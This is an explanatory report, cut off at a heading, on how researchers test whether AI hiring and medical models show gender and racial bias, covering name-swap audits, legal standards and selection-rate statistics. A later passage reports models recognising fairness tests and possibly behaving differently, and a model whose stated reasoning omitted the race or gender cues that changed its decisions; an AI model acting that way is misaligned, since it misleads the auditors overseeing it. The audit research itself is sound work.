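# Evidence on Whether AI Systems Reinforce Gender and Racial Bias

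## What counts as evidence that an AI system reinforces bias

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort job applications, lenders use them to price loans, and doctors use them to help with diagnosis. Developers build most of these systems from records of what people have done and written in societies where women and racial minorities have often fared worse. The worry that software would carry old inequalities forward predates today's AI. From 1982 to 1986, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that followed the pattern of past admissions, and it kept out as many as 60 women and ethnic-minority applicants a year. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) argues that AI systems reproduce past inequality and stereotypes, make the results seem objective, and pass the bias on because their output becomes part of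 the data that trains the next model.

People support this charge with similar-sounding claims that rest on different kinds of evidence, such as experiments on models and opinion surveys. One claim is that a language model, the AI behind chatbots, favors White applicants. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, about 24,000 pairs of job applications that were identical except for the name. The model advanced White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones. Another claim is that business leaders see a problem with bias in AI. A majority of the executives surveyed by the business school IMD in 2024 worried about bias in generative AI.

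The name test measures the system itself, and anyone with access to the same model can repeat it to check the result. The survey measures executives' opinions, which may come from an audit, a newspaper article or a general distrust of computers. According to IMD's *Who is GenAI leaving out and does it matter*, executives also worry about brand reputation, dissatisfied customers and lost competitiveness, and a company can have all these worries without having tested anything. Opinions can also favour AI. In a Pew Research Center poll, *Most Americans say racial bias is a problem in the workplace*, those who saw racial bias in hiring as a problem thought AI would improve matters, though Black adults were more sceptical. Neither this optimism nor the executives' worry has any bearing on the 2.12 points.

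### Bias, disparity and the law

A disparity is any measured difference in results between groups, whether or not something justifies it. Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves groups, when the task does not justify that difference. If a hospital needs interpreters who speak Spanish, a fair screener will advance Hispanic applicants at a higher rate than others, which is a disparity but not bias. Showing that a disparity reflects bias requires more information. The Gender Equity Policy Institute cites a large American online lender whose pricing model rated women as riskier borrowers than their repayment justified. The repayment records were needed to show bias, because higher prices for women would have shown only a disparity.

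Whether a task justifies differences in results between groups is partly a moral question, and more data will not always settle it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts two starting assumptions. The first is that the data reflect people's relevant qualities fairly, so differences between groups justify unequal results. The second is that the groups are equal in those qualities, so a difference in the data points to faulty measurement. Two researchers who agree on every number can therefore disagree about whether the results show bias, and it helps when they state which assumption they have made.

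American employment law draws a related distinction. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, forbids employers to refuse to hire someone "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Such a refusal is disparate treatment, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins describes as intentionally treating a person worse because of their group. The law protects everyone, so a recruiter may not reject applicants for being men or women. It also forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex to even out the results.

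Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule has unequal results. The U.S. Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A North Carolina power company had confined its Black workers to the labour department. It then required new hires in its better-paid departments to have a high school diploma, and later also to pass two general tests. In that state, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate. But white employees without diplomas were doing the same work satisfactorily, and the company had never seriously studied whether its requirements predicted performance. The Court held that an employer may not keep a requirement that shuts out Black workers unless it can show that the requirement relates to the job.

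A claim of this sort now goes through up to three steps. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. The second step is where the law comes closest to separating disparity from bias. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), asks of any screening device, including AI, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The EEOC is the federal agency that enforces Title VII.

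The legal categories fit software imperfectly. Disparate treatment requires intent, and although a name test can show that a name changed the answer, the employer may not have known that its software responds to names. The federal government is also challenging the doctrine of disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, rejects the EEOC's guidelines as unconstitutional and confines liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The EEOC has since proposed to rescind the guidelines. As SHRM, the association of human-resources professionals, points out, these moves do not bind the federal courts or remove disparate impact from the statute. They may well change who is liable for a gap, but they don't affect whether it exists.

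### How bias enters a system

Imagine a résumé screener. A retail chain buys it to score applications for store-manager jobs and to pass the best ones to a recruiter.

The vendor might build the program from ten years of the chain's hiring records. If the people who did that hiring preferred men, a program that predicts their choices accurately will favor men too. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) calls this historical bias, a mismatch between the world as it is and the values the model's makers want it to reflect. It can occur even when the records are perfect.

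Groups can also be underrepresented in the data. If the chain has employed very few Black managers, the screener's scores for Black applicants will be less reliable because it has few examples to learn from. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* notes that sparse data can also produce accidental correlations between group membership and whatever the system predicts. If the only four Black managers on record happened to work in a store that closed, the screener may give lower scores to résumés that share features with theirs.

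Deleting names and gender from applications only partly works as a remedy, because a women's college, a postcode or a two-year career gap can act as a proxy for the deleted information. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews research in which nine language models could still infer applicants' demographic identity from the ordinary prose of résumés after identifying details were removed. It also reviews research in which dialect alone was enough to change a model's decisions.

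Bias can also enter through the target, the quantity a system is built to predict. The chain wants good managers but has no direct measure of how good a manager is, so the vendor uses something the chain does record, such as how long a manager stayed. If women leave sooner because the stores refuse part-time hours, the screener will score women lower while predicting length of stay correctly. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* gives more serious examples, in which developers use arrests as a proxy for crime and the pain medication a doctor prescribed as a proxy for the patient's pain.

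Developers first train a language model on a vast body of text and then adjust its behaviour in a stage called post-training, which can push bias in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. The models from 2024 onwards either favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no clear gap, and most favoured women over men. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected and then moved closer to neutral. This explanation is plausible, but they compared finished models without varying the training, and their evidence for the earlier period comes from a single model.

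### Five claims about one screener

Someone who says that the chain's screener is part of the problem could mean any of these:

1. People believe that the screener is biased.
2. The screener is biased.
3. Many of the screeners in use are biased.
4. The screener's bias changes who gets a job.
5. Inequality is greater than it would be without the screener.

The claims grow roughly in strength, and each needs evidence that the one before it does not supply.

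A questionnaire with a decent sample is enough to support the claim about belief. If 60 of the chain's 100 recruiters call the screener biased, that is worth knowing, because recruiters who distrust a score may ignore it. But those 60 might have said the same about a screener with no gap.

Showing that the screener itself is biased requires testing it. For example, a tester might submit 5,000 pairs of applications, with each pair identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. If the screener advances 32% of the men and 30% of the women, the callback gap is two percentage points. If the gap holds up when the test is repeated, it shows that this screener was biased with these settings on this date.

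Those conditions matter because vendors usually sell a deployed system rather than a bare model. A deployed system is a product in real use, with its own instructions, data, cut-offs and human users. Gao and colleagues told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one applicant at a time with a few facts about the job, and accepted only "yes" or "no". The chain's screener might run on one of those models and still differ in all these respects, because it reads the full advertisement and ranks 300 people against each other. There is good reason to think that such details matter. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Vohra and Ravikiran varied only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical priority. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the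 choice between rating applicants and ranking them had effects about as large as the demographic ones. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of the job advertisement changes the bias. Using assertive rather than communal vocabulary shifts the result for gender, and using inclusive rather than culturally coded language shifts it for race.

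Closely related models also differ. In tests by Gao and colleagues, one of Meta's smaller Llama models favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while a larger Llama from later the same year showed no clear racial gap. If a vendor swaps one for the other in a routine update, last year's audit no longer describes the product. Even if a test finds no bias in the model, the product may still be biased, because the vendor may have added a ranking step fitted to the chain's old hiring records.

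Prevalence is the share of all systems in use that are biased. A count of known cases does not give this share, because twelve biased screeners might be twelve out of fifteen or twelve out of six hundred. Testers also tend to pick systems that they can get hold of or already suspect. To estimate prevalence, a researcher needs a list of the screeners that employers use and a random sample from it, preferably weighted towards screeners with more applicants. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models from eight companies, which is broader than testing one model, but they chose the models rather than sampling them from the products that employers use. Nine of the fourteen favoured Black names (seven after a strict correction for the number of tests), so even a sound finding that "many systems are biased" may not mean what readers expect if they assume the bias is against Black applicants.

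Whether the screener changes real decisions depends on how the recruiter uses the scores. The bias has no effect if the recruiter reads every application and ignores the scores, but even a slight bias can matter a good deal if the recruiter interviews only applicants at the top of the list. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, each group's scores follow a bell curve, and women's scores are a tenth of a standard deviation lower on average. A cut-off that lets through half of the men lets through 46% of the women, or 92 women for every 100 men. A cut-off that lets through only the top 5% of men lets through about 4% of women, or 81 for every 100 men. To learn what happens in practice, the chain would have to examine its recruiters' decisions, ideally in a trial that supplied scores for some vacancies, chosen at random, and withheld them for the rest.

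The last claim is that a system reinforces an inequality, which means that it keeps the inequality in place or widens it compared with what would happen without the system. Testing this claim requires a human baseline, the bias found when people make the same decision without AI. Suppose the screener's two-point gap in favour of men carries over unchanged to the interviews. Although biased, the screener shrinks the inequality if the chain's recruiters would favour men by five points on their own, but widens it if they would favour men by one point. A test of the screener alone cannot show which is the case.

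The St George's program followed earlier admissions, and many medical schools of the time selected in much the same way, so human selectors would presumably have rejected some of the 60 applicants a year too. The count shows that the program discriminated, but not how many more applicants it kept out than the staff would have, which is harder to measure.

A baseline also has to match the case. Gao and colleagues compare GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12 points with the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large employers. The comparison is useful, but the vacancies were different, and a model that answers "yes" or "no" can invite any number of people. For the retail chain, the realistic alternative to the screener may be a recruiter who reads only the first 40 of 300 applications, or a manager who hires a friend of a colleague. The alternative can also change over time. Suppose the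 recruiters' preference for men was two points when the chain bought the screener, and would have fallen to one point within five years as older managers retired. A screener that keeps the gap at two points has then reinforced the inequality, even though the gap in the chain's own figures would never widen.

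## Paired tests that change only the name

A paired test checks whether a decision changes between two cases that are identical except for a signal of gender or race. Economists ran such tests on human employers long before anyone ran them on software. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés that had either distinctively White or distinctively Black names. Employers called back applicants with White names about 50% more often. Gao and colleagues put the gap at roughly 3.2 percentage points on a callback rate of 6.5%.

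Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters ran a larger version of the experiment in 2022, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Later papers quote two different gaps from it. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues compare GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points with 1.6 points, which is the employers' gap after adjusting for employer and occupation. The model's gap is larger than that adjusted figure but about the same as the 2.1-point one.

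These experiments are persuasive because the experimenter assigns names to résumés at random. Real Black and White applicants may differ in schooling or experience, which complicates any comparison of how often employers select them. Random assignment makes the name independent of everything else in the application, so a consistent difference in callbacks must come from the name.

### From employers to language models

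Paired tests suit language models even better than they suit employers. A recruiter who receives two identical résumés under different names will notice, so field experimenters vary the résumés and assign the names at random. A language model answers each request without access to earlier ones unless the tester supplies them, so the tester can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name.

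Gao, Jiang and Yan drew real entry-level American job postings from a commercial database, choosing firms to resemble those in the 2022 experiment. For each of 6,006 postings they wrote four applicant profiles, with schools and former employers that fitted the area and the industry. They made two copies of each profile, one with a distinctively White name and one with a distinctively Black name from the name lists in the two field experiments, and kept education, work history, age and gender the same. This produced 24,024 pairs for each model. They sent each copy to each model separately, along with the firm, job title, location and date of the posting, and asked whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen.

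The callback gap is a subtraction:

callback gap = (share of White names advanced − share of Black names advanced) × 100

A pair can end in four ways: both applicants get a "yes" (*a* pairs), only the White name does (*b*), only the Black name does (*c*), or both get a "no" (*d*). Out of *n* pairs in total, the model advances (*a* + *b*)/*n* of the White names and (*a* + *c*)/*n* of the Black names. The gap between these rates is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, because *a* cancels out. Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer therefore don't affect the direction of the gap.

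Across 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo advanced only the White name in 953 and only the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The name made no difference in the other 22,628 pairs.

Could chance produce a split of 953 to 443? If the name had no effect on average, each split decision would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and 1,396 tosses should give about 698 heads. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, turns the imbalance into a single number:

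(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

The 1 is a small correction for the counts being whole numbers. Chance alone pushes the statistic above 3.84 about one time in twenty and above 10.83 about one time in a thousand, so a value of 185.6 is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the four pairs that share a posting are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues resampled whole postings 2,000 times, which gave a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

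The test needs a lot of pairs. An auditor with only 300 would expect about 17 split decisions from the same model, perhaps 12 to 5, and a statistic of about 2.1. The auditor would then mistake a real gap of two points for noise. Many small audits that report "no significant bias" could not have found a gap of this size.

How much a gap in percentage points matters also depends on the callback rate. In the 2004 study, employers called back 6.5% of applicants with Black names and 3.2 points more of those with White names, so White names received about 50% more callbacks. GPT-3.5-turbo answered "yes" for 91% of applicants, a far higher rate than the employers', so White names gained little in relative terms. But the model rejected about 10% of applicants with Black names and 8% of those with White names, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter.

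### Fourteen models under one prompt

The table lists results for all fourteen models, ordered by race gap. Positive numbers mean the results favoured White names or men, and negative numbers mean they favoured Black names or women. "n.s." marks a gap that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Model | "Yes" rate, race test | Race gap (points) | Only White / only Black name advanced | Gender gap (points) |
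|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 / 443 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | 871 / 904 | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | 428 / 467 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | 1,382 / 1,421 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | 1,099 / 1,183 | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 926 / 1,016 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 786 / 881 | no result |
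| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 381 / 527 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 / 354 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 / 571 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 / 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 543 / 792 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 / 895 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 / 2,183 | −0.84 |

For the gender test, Gao and colleagues paired a man's name with a woman's of the same race, which doubled the number of pairs to 48,048. Ten of the twelve later models with results favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku favoured them by 5.80 points, the largest gap in the study, though it showed no clear racial gap.

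Gao and colleagues interpret the table as a reversal between generations of models. OpenAI's models fit that interpretation well, going from +2.12 in May 2023 to −0.61 in July 2024 and to roughly zero in March 2026. Gao and colleagues also note that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, and they attribute both tendencies to post-training. This second pattern depends almost entirely on GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation across the thirteen models with both results is about 0.3, and it falls to about zero without GPT-3.5-turbo.

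The reversal has the same weakness, and all fourteen models answered a single prompt. Gao and colleagues turned off the step-by-step reasoning that the GPT-5 models normally do before answering. They asked each question only once, at a setting meant to make answers repeatable, so nobody knows how often a model would have given a different answer for the same application.

These studies also tested models rather than the products employers buy. The closest to a product test is *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, by Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup. They ran paired tests on a ranking pipeline like those used in matching software, taking 100 base candidates for five jobs and adding signals of gender, age, residence, language or disability. Candidates' scores and places on the shortlist stayed within the tolerances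 the researchers had set. Some measures of ranking stability and quality were borderline, one of them on the neutral baseline too. This was a small demonstration by a company with an interest in the result, and it did not test signals of race.

### Audits with other designs

The best-known result in this field is probably an older one, from Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They tested embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that White-associated names were favored in 85% of their comparisons and that Black men fared worst. Keita and colleagues add that female names were favored in only 11.1%. These percentages show how often a group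 was favored, not by how much, so they cannot be compared with a two-point gap in callbacks. A tiny preference that appeared in nearly every comparison would also give 85%. Embedding models also don't take instructions or answer questions, so findings about them do not carry over to chatbots.

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. They drew work experience, education, skills and names at random instead of using strict pairs, and relied on the large sample to even out differences other than the name. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, White women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. These small differences matter when an employer sets a cut-off. If only applicants scoring 80 or more go forward (about 35% of them),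 a Black man's chance falls by 1.4 percentage points and a Black woman's rises by 1.7. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), by the same researchers, extends the test to four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of them scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower.

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained the files of 801 people who had applied to teach in a Texas school district, including transcripts of their video interviews. They made eight versions of each file, one for every combination of four races and two genders. The models summarized each candidate and then gave a hiring rating from 1 to 5. Women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally scored moderately higher than White ones. The published article,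 *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reports differences in the same direction. Its *Supplemental Material* covers eleven models and converts the ratings into hiring rates. These differ by a few percentage points, and the differences are largest when the rating required for hiring is highest.

Other audits have examined pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models from 2023 and 2024 three separate questions about the same résumés. The models were more likely to hire the women and rated them as better qualified, but most models offered the women less money. Across all industries, the pay gap was under three cents on the dollar. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate a salary while playing either an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert. The average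 estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

Two further audits concern the test itself. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no gap in a simple screening task. When they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. In hiring, they found a callback gap of 0.2 points between Black and White names, with an uncertainty of half a point at most.

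| Audit | Models | What the model had to do | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | three embedding models | rank résumés against a job | White names ahead | women seldom ahead |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5, later four more | score from 0 to 100 | Black men lower | women higher |
| Gaebler and colleagues | eight, later eleven, from 2023–24 | summarise, then rate from 1 to 5 | minorities slightly higher | women slightly higher |
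| Gerszberg and colleagues | seven, from 2023–24 | rate, hire, set pay | not tested | women hired more, paid less |
| Karvonen and Marks | mostly 2024–25 | invite to interview, with company details | Black names higher | women higher |
| Gao and colleagues | fourteen, from 2023–26 | "yes" or "no" to a phone screen | sign varies by model | sign varies by model |
| Keita and colleagues | five, including GPT-3.5 | estimate a salary | inconsistent | men higher |
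| Vohra and Ravikiran | five, from 2026 | rate, decide, rank | no clear gap | no clear gap |

GPT-3.5 is the best place to look for an explanation because so many people have tested it. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured White names and men. An and colleagues found that it gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones, and Gaebler and colleagues found that it rated both women and minorities slightly higher. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes another audit, the JobFair benchmark, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry tested. Since three of these four audits found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, differences between model generations cannot fully explain the reversal on gender. It depends at least partly on how the testers put the question.

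Some of the disagreement may arise because studies tested different versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI issued several under that name, and Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024. But version differences cannot explain all of it. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé audits of the same version, one of which found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found neither.

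The kind of answer requested has a clearer effect on the gender gap. Gerszberg and colleagues kept the résumés and models fixed, and the gap reversed when they asked about pay instead of hiring. GPT-4o-mini's gap also reversed between two studies. It advanced women 1.85 points more often than men in Gao and colleagues' study, but estimated men's salaries $899 higher in Keita and colleagues' study. The comparison between studies is less direct because Keita and colleagues also described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". When they used the same words for both, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

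The share of applicants a model rejects may also matter. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 9% in the study by Gao and colleagues, while a cut-off of 80 in the study by An and colleagues would reject 65%. The first gap concerns the weakest applicants, and the second concerns those in the upper half. A model could easily treat names differently at those two points, and the Karvonen and Marks result with the "top 10%" instruction suggests that some do. An and colleagues tried six cut-offs on GPT-3.5's scores. Gaebler and colleagues tried every possible cut-off on their models' ratings and found the largest gaps at the highest ones. But both teams used different prompts and résumés from Gao and colleagues, so it remains a guess that rejection rates explain why GPT-3.5 favoured White names and men in Gao and colleagues' study but not in the other two.

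The more recent results conflict less than the table suggests. Since 2024, tests that ask a chatbot whether to advance an applicant have mostly found a small preference for Black names and for women, or no gap. The newest models still differ. GPT-5.4-mini shows no clear gap by race or gender, but GLM-5.1, released a month later, favours Black names by 1.60 points. The exception is the penalty for Black men that An and colleagues found in models from 2024.

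### A paired test in pain treatment

American clinicians give minority patients less pain treatment than White patients with similar complaints, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tests whether language models do the same. Young and Matthews wrote six cases of acute pain, such as a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone and a migraine, and presented each with patients of four races and two sexes. Some versions stated race and sex outright, and others suggested them only through the patient's name. The models rated the pain and recommended treatment. Young and Matthews then tested a larger set of 17 models on the same cases and on 50 more that clinicians had written.

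None of the 1,386 comparisons in the wider panel was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Pain ratings never differed by as much as one point on a scale of 0 to 10. The few differences that remained significant within a single model favoured Black patients.

The result for opioids is much weaker. The smaller study, which covered four models, could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. It could therefore have missed a bias as large as the 11-point gap in human care that the paper cites from one emergency department, where 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid.

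Young and Matthews also insist on sending the same case twice and counting how often the answer changes by itself, a check that most audits skip. They cite an experiment in which a clinical model changed its action in 8.7% of exact repeats, and in 17.9% where the decision concerned controlled drugs. In an earlier study of emergency triage, they found that changing the patient's gender changed the answer in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model. Repetition alone might produce about the low end of that range, so estimating how much gender added requires the repeat rate for the same model and task.

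Earlier work on the clinician-written cases found significant differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate today's post-training. That resembles the shift in hiring, though here too the older and newer studies differ in more than the model. Results varied far more between model configurations than between patient identities. The White male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% of one configuration's responses and in 93% of another's, although the configurations also differed in prompt format and in the software that ran the models.

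### Objections to name tests

A name suggests more than race. Lakisha may strike a reader as younger or poorer than Emily, and Keita and colleagues note that names also convey education, income and citizenship. Gao and colleagues used profiles that state the same age in both copies, which removes much of the concern about age. Class is harder to control for. Testers usually respond by using many names. Gaebler and colleagues drew on twenty for each combination of race and gender, and found that individual names had little effect of their own. This rules out a result that depends on one unusual name, but averaging over twenty names doesn't remove the class difference if every Black name on the list sounds poorer than every White one.

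Names can suggest income as well as race, so it helps to test a different cue. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership in a college alumni group, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which they judged comparable in standing and region. The models again favoured the candidates with the Black affiliation. Both cues are imperfect, but they gave the same result, which makes race the more likely cause. For an applicant, it makes little difference whether the software marked her down for her race or for the income her name suggests. The job justifies neither, so the gap is bias in both cases, though not necessarily racial bias.

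A name test gives only a lower bound on how much identity matters, because the rest of a résumé also carries traces of the applicant's background. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), nine models correctly inferred that background about three times in four from the prose of 620 résumés, even though the languages listed were the same in every version. A vendor could therefore delete the name, show no gap on any name test, and still sell a system that marks down applicants for a dialect or a women's sports club.

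A result from one prompt means very little if a few changed words can create or remove a gap, so several teams have tested different prompts. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-4 translate their prompt into a foreign language and back, which changed the wording but not the meaning. They also left out the interviews, added a reminder of anti-discrimination guidelines, and moved the school district from diverse Texas to a mostly White part of West Virginia. GPT-3.5 gave similar gaps every time. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two paraphrases in hiring and at first saw a large swing against Black names, but then noticed that the two groups had accidentally received different applications. When both groups received the same applications, the effect of the wording fell to about 0.01 points on a five-point scale.

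Adding content to the prompt does change the results. Every prompt that Karvonen and Marks used told the model not to discriminate, and in the simple task this seemed to work. Adding a company description raised the preference for Black candidates in Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model from 2 points to 11. A description of Meta, the owner of Facebook, produced a gap of 6 to 9 points in three commercial models. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, and came back when the instruction to be selective was added. Removing the passages about diversity from the company description made little difference, so those passages do not explain the gap. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found an effect in the opposite direction in six small models that anyone can download, where advertisements with words like "competitive" lowered the scores of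 female candidates. However, it stated gender outright and attributed most of the effect to that label. An employer therefore learns little from a test that leaves out its own advertisement and instructions.

More troublingly, a model may recognise the test and behave better than it would in real use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model the request it had been given earlier and asked what its purpose was. When the request had presented the same application side by side under four names, the models always picked "fairness test" from a list of options, and gave that answer 89% of the time without a list. They had also ranked all four candidates equal. But they also gave equal ranks when the four copies differed only in a hobby, so they may simply have been ranking identical applications equally.

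To get around this, Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the comparison by giving the models four applicants of different quality and rotating the names, so that over many requests each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and each place in the list. The models' responses now identified the task as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2% of the time. There was still no measurable gap between Black and White names. In hiring, an extra 12,000 listings made the estimates precise enough to rule out a penalty for Asian names as large as the 0.067 of a rank reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. Being first on the list raised an applicant by 0.11 of a rank, an effect about as large as, or larger than, any demographic effect they measured.

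That is good evidence for hiring and for those five models. In lending and triage, the data were too limited to rule out a penalty of that size. Nobody has run the disguised version on the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues tested, and recognising the test could distort those models' results in either direction. A model might suppress a preference for White names, or it might favour Black names because the request looks like a test. A model's stated reasons would not settle this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

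Finally, an average gap of zero can hide gaps that cancel out. Suppose a model judges 12,000 pairs for warehouse jobs and advances only the White name in 600 and only the Black name in 300, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. If it does the reverse for 12,000 office jobs, the overall gap is zero and McNemar's test will show no difference, even though the model is sorting people into jobs by race.

An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored Black candidates only 0.074 points below White candidates overall. It scored Black men 0.303 points below White men but Black women 0.156 points above White women, and these opposite gaps largely cancel out in the average.

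In the race test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-oss-120b looks fairer than Gemma-4-31B by the callback gap, yet five times as many of its decisions changed with the name. It reached different decisions in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, and these favoured each group almost equally often. Gemma-4-31B did so in only 547 pairs, but these favoured Black names so consistently that McNemar's statistic is about 47, against 0.5 for GPT-oss-120b. Some of GPT-oss-120b's changes may be instability, which repeat runs would reveal, and some may be opposite preferences in different jobs.

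*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) tested name effects in ranking by giving every candidate in a pool the same name, then replacing it with another name for all of them. Because this gave no candidate an advantage, the order should not have changed. In pools of 50, the top candidate changed 45.5% of the time. A candidate could therefore lose first place because of a name even when no group was favored over another.

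For hiring, the remedy is to publish the gap for each occupation, and for men and women separately within each race. Gao and colleagues report one race gap per model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* summarises Rozado's audit of 22 models, which covered 70 professions and found a preference for women in nearly every model. This makes it less likely that opposite gender gaps in different jobs cancel out. There is no comparable breakdown for race, and each occupation would need thousands of pairs.

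## Comparing selection rates in real decisions

Name tests use invented applicants. To find out how a system treats real applicants, an analyst needs records of who applied, which group each person belongs to and what the system decided. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, such as an interview. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a screener advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.8.

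Under the four-fifths rule, American enforcement agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (also called disparate impact). *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination and that the EEOC itself calls it "merely a rule of thumb". The rule comes from 1978 federal guidelines, probably the ones the EEOC has proposed to rescind. That proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

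Similar gaps in percentage points can produce very different impact ratios. The callback gaps in the 2004 field experiment and in the test of GPT-3.5-turbo by Gao and colleagues differed by only about one percentage point, but the impact ratios for Black names were 0.67 and 0.98. The model would easily pass the four-fifths rule despite its preference for White names. A screener that advanced 95% of men and 80% of women would also pass, with a ratio of 0.84, although it rejected women four times as often as men.

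Small numbers cause a different problem. If an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but two more women would have closed the gap. Analysts therefore usually add a test of statistical significance:

z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. If the true rates were equal, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about one time in twenty by chance. For the ten men and ten women, z is 0.9, but it rises to 9.1 with 1,000 of each and the same selection rates.

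### Which applicants to compare

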